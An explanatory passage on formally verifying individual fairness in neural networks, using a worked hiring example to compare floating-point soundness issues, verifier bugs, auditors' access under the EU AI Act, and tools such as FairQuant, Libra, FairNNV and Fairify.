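Higher access matters most when no violation turns up, because only a proof can then say anything about the records nobody tried.

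### Rounding and the applicant at the threshold

The network outputs exactly 0 for the man with an interview score of 1 and no experience, so he is rejected only because Kim and colleagues chose the rule "hire above 0". Under the rule "hire at 0 or above", the network would hire him too, for a total of 23 of the 30 men, and the parity ratio would rise from 0.786 to 23/28 = 0.821. The choice between > and ≥ in the specification therefore determines whether the network passes the 0.8 threshold.

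Computers complicate this because they store most numbers in floating point, a binary format with a limited number of digits. Neither 0.2 nor 0.7 has an exact binary form, so the computer stores the nearest value it can represent and rounds again after each operation. The table shows four versions of the calculation for the same man, always under the rule "hire above 0".

| Weights | Arithmetic | His score | Hired? | Parity ratio |
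|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact decimals | Exact | 0 | No | 0.786 |
| Rounded to 32 bits | Exact | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Yes | 0.821 |
| Rounded to 32 bits | 32-bit | 0 | No | 0.786 |
| Rounded to 64 bits | 64-bit | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Yes | 0.821 |

The difference between the two middle rows leads to a false certificate. A verifier that uses the stored 32-bit weights but computes in exact arithmetic will prove that the network passes the 0.8 threshold, even though the network fails it when run in 32-bit arithmetic. The result can also depend on the processor. Some processors can multiply and subtract in one step, rounding only once, and on those the 32-bit version may hire him too.

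Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for a network in exact arithmetic but unsound for the same network when deployed. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Changing the order of additions can also change the result, and parallel systems may change the order from one run to the next. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested could be wrong about a deployed network, including those that account for their own rounding errors.

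How much rounding matters in practice depends largely on whether anyone has an interest in exploiting it. Murray (*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, 2026) tested a certifier for image classifiers that uses exact arithmetic and that other researchers had formally proved correct. It guarantees that all images within a certain distance of a given image receive the same label. Murray found pairs of images that broke this guarantee in 32-bit arithmetic for all three models tested, but only at distances of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to be of practical interest. At the distances normally used, a search of the certified test images found no violations. But Murray also showed that someone who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary images at normal distances, with little loss of accuracy. A company that verifies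 its own model in good faith can therefore worry less about rounding than a regulator who receives weights from a company that may want to deceive it.

Murray's solution is to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs and issue a certificate only when the margin is larger than that movement. The certifier rejected every certificate the experiments had refuted and still took only milliseconds per image. It lost few certificates on most models but noticeably more on one.

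The same idea works for the hiring network if the verifier counts a decision as settled only when the score is above 0.001 or below −0.001. Rounding errors in this network are thousands of times smaller than that. All but one of the 60 applicants score at least 0.04 away from zero, so their decisions are settled. The remaining man's decision is unsettled, which leaves the parity ratio between 0.786 and 0.821. That range includes the 0.8 threshold, so the correct answer is "undecided" until someone specifies the arithmetic.

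#### Verifying the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. General-purpose software verifiers can in principle do this for a network written in C. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the tools got 11% right and 3% wrong, and reached no verdict on the rest. Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms, and the other ten reported unsafe code as safe.

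In one test case, rounding breaks a property that looks obvious. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and about 0.93749994 for an input of 15.000003. Rounding alone could therefore invalidate a proof that more experience never lowers an applicant's score.

The tools did best on single layers, where they solved 42% of the problems on average, but they solved fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. The 2024 version of ESBMC, which the researchers help to develop, solved 162 problems with no errors. The 2025 version solved 231 but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors. For now, software verification can check small components but can't replace a neural network verifier.

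### Errors in the verifier

Even with a perfect description of the system, a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Researchers usually look for bugs by comparing tools, but this fails when one tool claims a proof and no other can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, so that any claimed proof for these cases must be wrong. The well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all made such claims.

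The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a shared library that made a wrong assumption about pooling layers, which average neighbouring values in an image. The library's developers corrected the error after receiving the test cases. None of the tools returned a false result on the benchmark's plain, fully connected ReLU networks, the kind most fairness studies use. This is reassuring, but the benchmark tested robustness, whereas verifying fairness requires comparing two records.

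Ladner and colleagues list at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for 8 of the 13 tools in the 2026 verification competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one and solved 3,164 problems, while NeuralSAT had 94 and solved 2,637. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955. These totals overstate the number of false proofs because they also include correct reports of a violation that lack a valid counterexample.

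The organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted correct. In 2026 they required inputs to satisfy the specification exactly. If an output missed the required value by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on the details of the calculation.

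Some researchers try to prove the verifiers themselves correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of the verifier VeRAPAk. A verifier can instead write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Marabou can do this, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe a separate checker for its proofs. The checker uses exact arithmetic, which makes it somewhat slower. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, an auditor can reduce the risk by running two verifiers that do not share a library.

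### Who can obtain access

Developers have everything in the first table, or can produce it. An employer that rents a hiring tool may see only scores or recommendations, and has to negotiate for more. Outside auditors' access depends on their contracts. Casper and colleagues reported in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary external audits of leading AI systems had relied on black-box access and limited documentation.

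Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets auditors only query a system and see its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures. They also cannot separately examine parts of the system, such as a filter that acts before or after the model. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases alone. Casper and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny requires more access, and that auditors should disclose how much access they had.

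*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by mathbabe, is a reply from a practising auditor of algorithms. The author obtains all the available historical data and examines how the system treated real people, rather than guessing at inputs. On this view, an auditor should establish whether a system harms a group and leave the developer to find the faulty component, because doing both would give the auditor a conflict of interest. The author also holds that the system's internal reasoning does not matter as long as it consistently passes a good set of tests.

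Much of this disagreement depends on which property is being checked. Historical data are well suited to measuring selection rates among past applicants, and they include the effects of preprocessing, rounding and human overrides, which a proof can miss. They cannot establish dependency fairness across a domain, because few past applicants will have had an exact counterpart of the other sex. Casper and colleagues are right that outputs alone are insufficient to establish that property. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examining when auditors need more. It also observes that query results reflect how a system behaves in practice, so it may be useful to verify the weights and then send a sample of records to the live system to check that its decisions match those of the verified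 network.

Providers have reasons to refuse access to a model's weights, which are valuable and easy to copy, and wider access increases the risk of a leak. Google also argued in 2021, when lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. To address the security concern, they propose secure research facilities, legal safeguards and interfaces that let auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. Such interfaces suit fairness verification well because the auditor needs only the verdict and any counterexample pairs. The auditor would still have to trust that the provider had loaded the right model, a problem that zero-knowledge proofs address.

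Regulators can sometimes compel access. Article 74 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, to give the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. An authority can also obtain source code by making a reasoned request, but only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and only if it has exhausted audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. The authority must keep what it obtains confidential.

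The article does not mention weights. The source code of a neural network may do little more than load a file of weights and multiply, so an authority could receive all the code and still be unable to run a verifier. Annex VII of the Act explicitly lets the independent bodies that certify some high-risk systems request the trained model and its parameters once other methods have failed. But providers of hiring systems assess their own compliance, so this route does not normally apply to them.

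Article 74 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Until they apply, this weakens authorities' power to obtain source code, because an authority can hardly need the code to assess compliance with rules that do not yet bind the provider.

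## Checking individual fairness by propagating bounds

A verifier with access to the network's weights can calculate bounds on the scores of many applicants at once. It does this by bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. If the bounds place every woman and every man in some part of the input domain above the hiring threshold, each woman there gets the same decision as her male counterpart. This proves dependency fairness for that part of the domain without checking individual records. The arithmetic takes little compute, but it is hard to keep the bounds close to the true range of scores.

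### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range. Suppose a hidden unit has bias b and receives inputs with weights wᵢ, each input lying between lᵢ and uᵢ. The unit's sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower limit and every input with a negative weight is at its upper limit. Ma and colleagues write this as

lower limit = b + Σᵢ (max(0, wᵢ) · lᵢ + min(0, wᵢ) · uᵢ)

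upper limit = b + Σᵢ (max(0, wᵢ) · uᵢ + min(0, wᵢ) · lᵢ).

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

For the women in the hiring example, the interview score x₁ runs from 1 to 5 and experience x₃ from 0 to 5. The sum in h₁ lies between 2 and 10 + 6 = 16, and the sum in h₂ between −1 and −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. After ReLU, h₁ is in [2, 16] and h₂ is in [0, 1.8]. The score is 0.2h₁ − h₂, so it lies between 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 and 3.2 − 0 = 3.2.

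The true scores range only from −0.2 to 2.6, even if fractional values are allowed. Each hidden unit's range is exact, but the last step introduces an error by treating the two units as if they could vary independently. A score of −1.4 is impossible because it would require both h₁ = 2, which only a woman with no experience has, and h₂ = 1.8, which requires five years of experience.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) calls this the dependency problem. Its simplest example is a network that computes 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. The result is x, so it lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2].

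### Symbolic bounds

ReluVal, a tool by Wang and colleagues, reduces this error by carrying formulas through the network and substituting the ranges only at the end. It can then simplify 2x − x to x before computing any limits. The formulas also simplify in the hiring network for men with an interview score of 3. The sum in h₂ is 0.1 + 0.4x₃, which is always positive, so the unit is always active and the network's score simplifies to 1.2 − 0.16x₃, which gives exact limits of 0.4 and 1.2. On the networks Wang and colleagues tested, these symbolic intervals removed about 86% of the error of plain interval arithmetic.

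The simplification fails when a unit is active for some records and inactive for others, because no single linear formula describes its output. ReluVal then replaces the formula with a plain range, which does not track how the unit's output depends on the inputs. h₂ is such a unit for the women as a whole. Replacing it with [0, 1.8] gives limits of −1.4 and 3.2 again, so symbolic intervals alone do not improve the limits here.

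A second tool from the same group, Neurify, keeps part of the connection. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose the bent graph of ReLU between two parallel straight lines. If a unit's sum s lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then

u/(u − l) · s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u/(u − l) · (s − l).

This is a linear relaxation: it allows outputs that the unit cannot produce, but both limits are linear formulas in the inputs. For the women's h₂, l = −1 and u = 1.8, so the slope is 1.8/2.8 = 0.643 and

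−0.129x₁ + 0.257x₃ ≤ h₂ ≤ −0.129x₁ + 0.257x₃ + 0.643.

Subtracting these limits from 0.2h₁ = 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ gives

0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃ − 0.643 ≤ score ≤ 0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃.

Each year of experience adds 0.24 to the score through h₁ and, in the relaxed formula, subtracts 0.257 through h₂, so the two effects almost cancel. Plain intervals cannot capture this cancellation, because by the last layer they no longer record that both units depend on the same x₃. The lower limit is now −0.2, at x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 5, and the upper limit is 2.64, at x₁ = 5 and x₃ = 0.

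| | Plain intervals | Symbolic bounds with relaxation | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's scores | [−1.4, 3.2] | [−0.2, 2.64] | [−0.2, 2.6] |
| Men's scores | [−2.0, 3.3] | [−0.8, 2.37] | [−0.8, 2.28] |

Relaxing a unit introduces an error of at most −lu/(u − l), which is 0.643 for the women's h₂. Replacing the unit with a plain range can introduce an error as large as u, which is 1.8 here. The difference matters more in deep networks, where errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones. However, relaxation is looser than the plain range in some places, because its lower line lets h₂ fall to −0.64, although ReLU is never negative.

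Other tools draw the lines differently, and *Reduced Products of Abstract Domains for Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Mazzucato and Urban, 2021) compares several choices. One of them, DeepPoly, uses the same upper line but takes either 0 or s as the lower line. For the hiring network's women, that would raise the upper limit on the score from 2.64 to 3.0. No choice is best for every network, so Mazzucato and Urban's tool can run several side by side and keep the tightest limits any of them finds for each unit.

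### How FairQuant uses the bounds

FairQuant, the tool by Kim and colleagues, applies these bounds to dependency fairness. It starts with the whole domain as one region and propagates bounds through the network twice, once with the protected attribute set to 0 and once with it set to 1. The region is fair if both score ranges lie entirely on the same side of the threshold, and unfair if they lie entirely on opposite sides. Otherwise the region is undecided, and FairQuant splits it in two and repeats the procedure on each half. A protected attribute with three values needs three propagations, and the region is fair only if all three score ranges lie on the same side of the threshold.

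The ranges for the whole hiring domain, [−0.2, 2.64] for women and [−0.8, 2.37] for men, both contain 0, so the domain is undecided. FairQuant then splits it by either interview score or experience, picking the attribute that could change the network's output most. It estimates this change by multiplying the attribute's largest possible gradient by the width of its range. An extra interview point adds 0.4 to the output through h₁, and another 0.2 through h₂ if that unit is active, so the gradient for interview score is between 0.4 and 0.6. The gradient for experience is between −0.16 and 0.24. The estimates are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so FairQuant splits by interview score. A poor choice would slow the verification but could not produce a false proof.

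The split separates interview scores of 1 to 3 from scores of 4 and 5. In the upper region, the network's scores lie in [1.49, 2.65] for women and [1.00, 2.36] for men. Both ranges are above zero, so everyone in this region gets the job, and FairQuant certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%, as fair. Plain intervals would have left this region undecided, because their lower limit for the men is −0.2. The lower region is still undecided, so FairQuant splits it again and certifies the six pairs with an interview score of 3, which brings the total to 60%.

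Kim and colleagues end the example there. The table continues it by hand until no further progress is possible.

| Interview score | Years of experience | Women's scores | Men's scores | Verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 0–5 | [1.49, 2.65] | [1.00, 2.36] | Fair | 12 |
| 3 | 0–5 | [1.00, 1.62] | [0.40, 1.20] | Fair | 6 |
| 2 | 0–3 | [0.72, 1.07] | [0.12, 0.60] | Fair | 4 |
| 2 | 4–5 | [0.40, 0.56] | [−0.20, −0.04] | Unfair | 2 |
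| 1 | 4–5 | [−0.20, −0.04] | [−0.80, −0.64] | Fair | 2 |
| 1 | 1–3 | [0.12, 0.44] | [−0.48, −0.16] | Unfair | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | Undecided | 1 |

The fair regions now contain 24 of the 30 pairs, so the certified share is 80%, which equals the true figure. The certified share is the proven minimum proportion of the domain that the network treats fairly. The last row shows a small gap in FairQuant's published rules, which require a range to be strictly above or strictly below 0. They can never settle the pair in which the man scores exactly 0, even though the network rejects him.

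#### What the certified share measures

The certified share depends on how FairQuant measures the size of a region. By default, every record has equal weight, but Kim and colleagues note that the method could use a realistic population distribution instead. If interview scores and experience could take any value within their ranges, the hiring network's fair share would be 84% instead of 80%. Impossible records also count, because FairQuant works on boxes. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same kind of region for ReluVal.

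FairQuant also discards useful information by computing the two score ranges separately. Suppose the employer sets both weights on sex to zero. The network then treats every pair equally, but both groups' scores have the range [−0.2, 2.64], which contains 0, so FairQuant still leaves the whole domain undecided. Splitting would eventually certify all 30 pairs. With continuous attributes, however, some thin regions along the threshold would stay undecided no matter how long FairQuant ran. An analysis that tracked the difference between the two runs, unit by unit, would immediately show that this difference is always zero.

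#### When FairQuant stops splitting

Wang and colleagues proved for ReluVal that repeated splitting can make the bounds as precise as desired in a finite number of steps. That number can be enormous when there are many attributes, so FairQuant stops early. It stops splitting a region after 20 successive splits, when the region covers about a millionth of the domain. After 15 splits, it also tests up to ten random pairs from each undecided region. If one violates fairness, FairQuant records the counterexample and stops splitting that region. The whole region then counts as undecided, even if nearly every pair in it is fair.

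Neurify splits on a hidden unit instead of an attribute, with one case where the unit is active and one where it is inactive. This would suit the hiring network, where only h₂ changes state, so two cases would make the formulas exact. But the resulting regions have slanted edges, and their sizes are much harder to calculate than those of boxes. FairQuant needs these sizes to add up the certified share.

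### Why robustness verifiers fit poorly

α,β-CROWN, which Kim and colleagues describe as the best robustness verifier at the time of their study, also propagates bounds, but it normally checks local robustness, within a small neighbourhood of one given input. To cover a whole population, someone would have to enlarge that neighbourhood until it contained the entire domain. A proof would then require the network to hire everybody or nobody. This works for hiring applicants with interview scores of 3 or more, who all get the job. It fails for any region in which one pair is hired and another rejected, however fairly the network treats each pair.

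Kim and colleagues therefore tried α,β-CROWN on a merged network made of two copies of the original, one of which receives a woman's record and the other the matching man's. Fairness then becomes a property of a single network, namely that the two copies always make the same decision. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds, which shows that the networks are unfair but not whether they mistreat one pair in a billion or half the population. Splitting the domain and checking the merged network on each region could give a certified share, but this would amount to FairQuant's procedure with a different way of computing the bounds.

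### How FairQuant performed

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on 32 networks, 25 of them from Biswas and Rajan. The networks predict whether a bank's customers will respond to marketing (Bank), whether borrowers are good credit risks (German), whether people earn over $50,000 (Adult) and whether defendants will reoffend (Compas). They ran FairQuant for up to 30 minutes per network on a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory.

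| Dataset | Protected attribute | Inputs | Networks | Most hidden units | Certified share | Undecided share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Age | 16 | 8 | 300 | 84–96% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 s |
| German | Age | 20 | 5 | 124 | 33–99.8% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult | Sex | 13 | 12 | 200 | 19–91% | 9–81% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| Compas | Race | 6 | 7 | 10,000 | 97–98% | 0% | 0.01–101 s |

FairQuant finished within the time limit on all 32 networks and found counterexamples in each, so none satisfies dependency fairness over its whole domain. The networks differ in how much of the domain FairQuant certified as fair.

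FairQuant's results look most impressive on Compas, where it fully resolved a network with 10,000 hidden units in 101 seconds, proving 97.59% of the domain fair and 2.40% unfair. This shows that FairQuant can process a large network, but it gives little evidence of how tight the bounds are over wide regions, because the published percentages imply that the domain is tiny. On the smallest Compas network, two counterexamples found by Fairify count as 0.32% of the domain, so the domain contains only about 625 pairs. All of them could be run through the largest network in seconds, without a verifier. A domain of this size also takes only about ten successive splits to reduce to single pairs, so FairQuant can finish before its rule for abandoning regions takes effect at 15 splits.

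The Adult networks are harder to verify because they have 12 unprotected attributes. Twenty splits are fewer than two per attribute, so many regions are still wide when FairQuant stops. For AC-5, a network with 128 hidden units, FairQuant certified 19% of the domain as fair and left 81% undecided, where it found 71,012 counterexamples. It did not prove any region entirely unfair, either for AC-5 or for the other Bank, German and Adult networks. The true unfair share of AC-5 could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 81%.

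A network can have a high certified share without being useful. The German networks GC-5 and GC-4 have the two highest shares (99.80% and 99.65%), and their accuracies are 69% and 71%. About 70% of the people in this dataset are good credit risks, so a network that approved everybody would be about as accurate. GC-4 and GC-5 may have near-perfect shares because they make the same decision about almost everyone.

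#### The comparison with Fairify

Kim and colleagues ran Fairify, which uses a logic solver instead of bounds, on the same 32 networks. It found counterexamples in 20 of them, ran out of memory on two Compas networks and timed out on a third before checking any part of the domain. On GC-5, it searched for 30 minutes without finding a violation, while FairQuant found nine in 1.24 seconds. FairQuant also certified a larger share of the domain on every network.

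Comparing the tools by certified share is less fair to Fairify than comparing them by speed. Fairify divides the domain into a fixed number of parts beforehand and stops work on a part as soon as it finds one counterexample. On the German network GC-3, it settled 200 of 201 parts within eight minutes, finding six free of violations and 194 with at least one. Kim and colleagues count the six as a certified share of 2.98%, compared with 58.44% for FairQuant, and treat nearly everything else as undecided. Fairify's low percentage on this network mostly reflects its large parts and its yes-or-no verdicts.

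### Libra and exact descriptions of unfair regions

Libra, which predates both tools, uses bounds only as a first step. In the 2021 version described by Mazzucato and Urban, a forward pass computes bounds for a region and counts the hidden units that could be either active or inactive. If there are too many, Libra splits the region along a randomly chosen unprotected attribute and repeats the pass. It stops analyzing regions that become too small and passes the others to a second, backward analysis.

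The backward analysis is exact. It starts from each possible decision and works back through the layers to find all the inputs that lead to it. Along the way, it considers the active and inactive cases of each unsettled unit separately. Libra then ignores the protected attribute and looks for overlaps between the inputs that lead to different decisions. Any overlap is a set of people for whom the protected attribute changes the outcome.

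In the hiring network, women get the job when x₃ < 3.75x₁, and men are rejected when x₃ ≥ 3.75(x₁ − 1). The overlap is

3.75(x₁ − 1) ≤ x₃ < 3.75x₁.

This one line describes all six violations. It covers zero to three years of experience at an interview score of 1 and four and five years at a score of 2. At higher scores it would require more than five years. It also includes the man who scores exactly 0, whose case FairQuant's rules could not settle. A developer can learn more from such a description than from a list of counterexamples, because it shows which applicants are affected and where the unfair treatment ends.

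Libra's percentages are less precise than its descriptions of unfair regions, because it estimates a region's size by drawing a box around it. A single box around the overlap above would cover a third of the continuous hiring domain, although the overlap covers only 16%.

The exact analysis is also slow, since every unsettled unit can double the number of cases. Kim and colleagues report that Libra takes several hours on a network with 20 hidden units, even with several processors. But Mazzucato and Urban say that the first version had already handled much larger networks than the small ones in their own tests. Both can be true, because the running time depends on how many units are unsettled, and users can restrict the analysis to part of the domain. In one example, better scheduling also cut the time for the backward analysis from about 22 minutes to five.

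### FairNNV and fairness around individual people

*FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez et al., 2024) limits the computation needed for exact analysis by examining only inputs near individual records instead of the whole domain. It draws 100 people at random from a dataset, changes each person's protected attribute and allows the other numerical attributes to vary by up to ε. The tool then computes every output the network can produce for these inputs and checks whether the decision stays the same. The Verified Fairness score is the percentage of the 100 people for whom it can prove this.

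To represent sets of inputs, the tool uses star sets. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all points of the form

x = c + Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with Pα ≤ q,

where c is a central point, the vᵢ are directions in which x can move, and the matrix P and vector q limit the coefficients αᵢ. A linear layer transforms c and the vᵢ and leaves the limits unchanged, so the calculation is exact and keeps all dependencies between units. A ReLU whose input can be positive or negative cuts the star set in two. In the worst case, a network with N hidden units produces 2ᴺ star sets, but small neighbourhoods usually produce far fewer.

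With ε = 0, the scores were 87–89% on three Adult networks, 74–77% on three German ones and 84–89% on three Bank ones. Computing these scores doesn't require a verifier, because each person has only one counterpart and both records can be run through the network. The scores are also sample estimates of the figure for the whole dataset. A score of 89% from 100 people has a margin of error of about six percentage points, whereas FairQuant's certified share involves no sampling.

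The exact analysis becomes useful when ε is greater than 0 and each person has infinitely many counterparts. FairNNV is now part of NNV3, a general verification tool released in 2026. Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV3 on two Adult networks.

| Verified Fairness score | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hidden units | 89% | 87% | 81% | 69% | 50% | 22% |
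| 50 hidden units | 87% | 86% | 82% | 71% | 50% | 27% |

The verification time for the larger network rose from 0.72 seconds at ε = 0 to 98.70 seconds at ε = 0.10. Small changes in age or working hours can also move a person across the decision threshold, so the falling scores do not measure sex bias alone.

The 2024 study also tested adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict the protected attribute from the first network's predictions and penalises the first network when the second is correct. Debiasing three Adult networks brought the selection rates and error rates of women and men closer together but generally lowered the networks' Verified Fairness scores. Tumlin and colleagues suggest that debiasing works for the kinds of people in the training data but not for the less common records that the verifier also checks.

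A simpler possible explanation is that the measures that improved compare groups, while the Verified Fairness score compares individuals. A change in training can easily improve one and worsen the other. For example, if debiasing moved more people close to the threshold, fewer people would keep the same decision when their other attributes varied. The score also counts people as unverified when the tool runs out of time, so a network that is harder to analyse can score lower without being less fair.

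## Checking individual fairness with exact solvers

Bound propagation leaves a region undecided when its bounds are too loose. An exact solver instead searches for a counterexample pair until it finds one or proves that none exists. Because this search can take very long, much of the work on solvers is about making the problem smaller first.

### Writing the question as constraints

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. It either finds values that meet all of them and returns "satisfiable", or proves that no such values exist and returns "unsatisfiable". Biswas and Rajan give the solver the conditions for a fairness violation, so "satisfiable" means it found a pair of inputs that violates fairness, and "unsatisfiable" means it proved that no such pair exists.

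The conditions describe two copies of the network that share every input except the protected one. For the hiring network, let w₁ and w₂ be the woman's hidden units, m₁ and m₂ the man's, and W and M their scores:

1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ x₃ ≤ 5, both whole numbers

w₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 1.2x₃), w₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.4x₃)

m₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + 1.2x₃ + 0.5), m₂ = ReLU(−0.2x₁ + 0.4x₃ + 0.7)

W = 0.2w₁ − w₂, M = 0.2m₁ − m₂

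(W > 0 and M ≤ 0) or (W ≤ 0 and M > 0)

Each ReLU is an either-or condition, because h = ReLU(s) means that either s ≥ 0 and h = s, or s < 0 and h = 0. The values x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 satisfy every condition on the list because they give the earlier counterexample pair, in which the woman scores 0.12 and the man scores −0.48.

To find such values, the solver chooses one side of each either-or condition, which leaves only linear inequalities, and checks whether any record meets them. Four ReLUs allow 16 combinations, but all except three can be ruled out here. w₁ and m₁ are always active, and m₂ can't be inactive while w₂ is active, because the man's sum is always 0.7 higher.

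| w₂ | m₂ | Woman's score | Man's score | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ | 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ + 0.1 | None |
| Inactive | Active | 0.4x₁ + 0.24x₃ | 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ − 0.6 | x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 |
| Active | Active | 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ | 0.6x₁ − 0.16x₃ − 0.6 | The other five |

The network cannot hire the man and reject the woman in any of these cases. If the last condition required only that outcome, the solver would return "unsatisfiable", which would prove that the network never favours a man over an otherwise identical woman.

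Small details of the encoding can change the solver's answer. Biswas and Rajan's published formula requires one score strictly above zero and one strictly below, so it excludes the pair in the middle row, where the man scores exactly 0. If the domain contained only this pair, the solver would return "unsatisfiable" even though the network hires the woman and rejects the man.

The second copy also makes the search much harder because it squares the number of combinations. A network with nine hidden units has 512 combinations, and two copies have 262,144.

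### How Fairify shrinks the problem

Before calling the solver, Fairify splits each attribute's range into pieces of limited size and treats every combination of pieces as a separate part of the domain. In the main tests, this produced 201 parts for the German credit networks, 510 for the Bank networks and 16,000 for the Adult networks.

Within each part, Fairify uses interval arithmetic to find hidden units that are always inactive, and deletes them. It also removes the ReLU from units that are always active. In the part of the hiring domain with interview scores of 4 and 5 and no experience, the sum in h₂ is at most −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1 for either sex, so Fairify can delete h₂. Since h₁ is always active, the score is 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂. This is positive for everyone, and the solver has no cases left to try.

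Fairify then runs the solver Z3 for up to 100 seconds. If that isn't enough, it runs 1,000 random records through the network, deletes units that stayed inactive and look unimportant, and tries for another 100 seconds. Deleting these units can change the network's decisions, because a unit that was inactive for 1,000 records may be active for others. A proof obtained this way covers only the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the reduced network and measured no loss of accuracy. If a developer keeps the original, any part proved only this way remains undecided.

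Fairify settled 19 of 25 networks within 30 minutes and found all 19 unfair. With an hour per network, longer solver limits and smaller parts, it found violations in three of the other six, but it did not prove any whole network fair in either run.

For one Bank network, BM-6, Fairify settled all 510 parts and proved 354 of them fair. On each of the Adult networks, it got through less than 5% of the parts. For AC-5, it tried only ten of the 16,000 parts, finding violations in three and running out of time on the other seven. It could still give a verdict on the whole network because a single violation was enough.

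Fairify's success depended on deleting neurons. When Biswas and Rajan divided the domain but left the networks intact, the solver still settled only one of the 25 networks. Fairify removed an average of 96% of the neurons in one Bank network but only 11% in AC-11, an Adult network with 40 neurons, and it settled none of the nine parts of AC-11 that it tried.

Solvers can also check other versions of a fairness property with only a few changed conditions. Biswas and Rajan asked whether networks were fair when two people could also differ in another attribute, such as marital status, and whether the networks were fair to a particular group, such as people with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate. For the two sets of queries that let another attribute differ, Fairify settled 21 and 22 of the 25 networks within an hour, again always by finding a violation.

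### Finding the largest gap between similar people

A mixed-integer program can find the largest value of a quantity, which suits similarity-based individual fairness. It replaces each either-or condition with a variable z that must be 0 or 1. For w₂, whose sum s lies between −1 and 1.8, the conditions are

w₂ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ s, w₂ ≤ 1.8z, w₂ ≤ s + 1 − z.

If z = 1, they force w₂ = s, and if z = 0, they force w₂ = 0.

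Suppose an auditor wants the largest possible value of W − M. The solver first lets every z take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but allows outputs that the network can't produce. For the hiring network, this gives an upper limit of 0.79. The solver then tries z = 0 and z = 1 separately for m₂, and the limit falls to 0.6, which is the true maximum. An auditor who would accept a gap of 0.8 could stop after the first step.

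*Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, by Elias Benussi and colleagues, uses this method to bound the gap in predicted probability between any two people in the domain who are within distance ε of each other. The method must also encode the sigmoid function that turns scores into probabilities, because the same gap in scores can mean very different gaps in probability. Scores of −0.5 and 0.5 correspond to 38% and 62%, while scores of 4.5 and 5.5 correspond to 98.9% and 99.6%. Benussi and colleagues enclose the curved sigmoid between chains of straight lines, which can be as close to it as the user wants, while ReLU needs no approximation.

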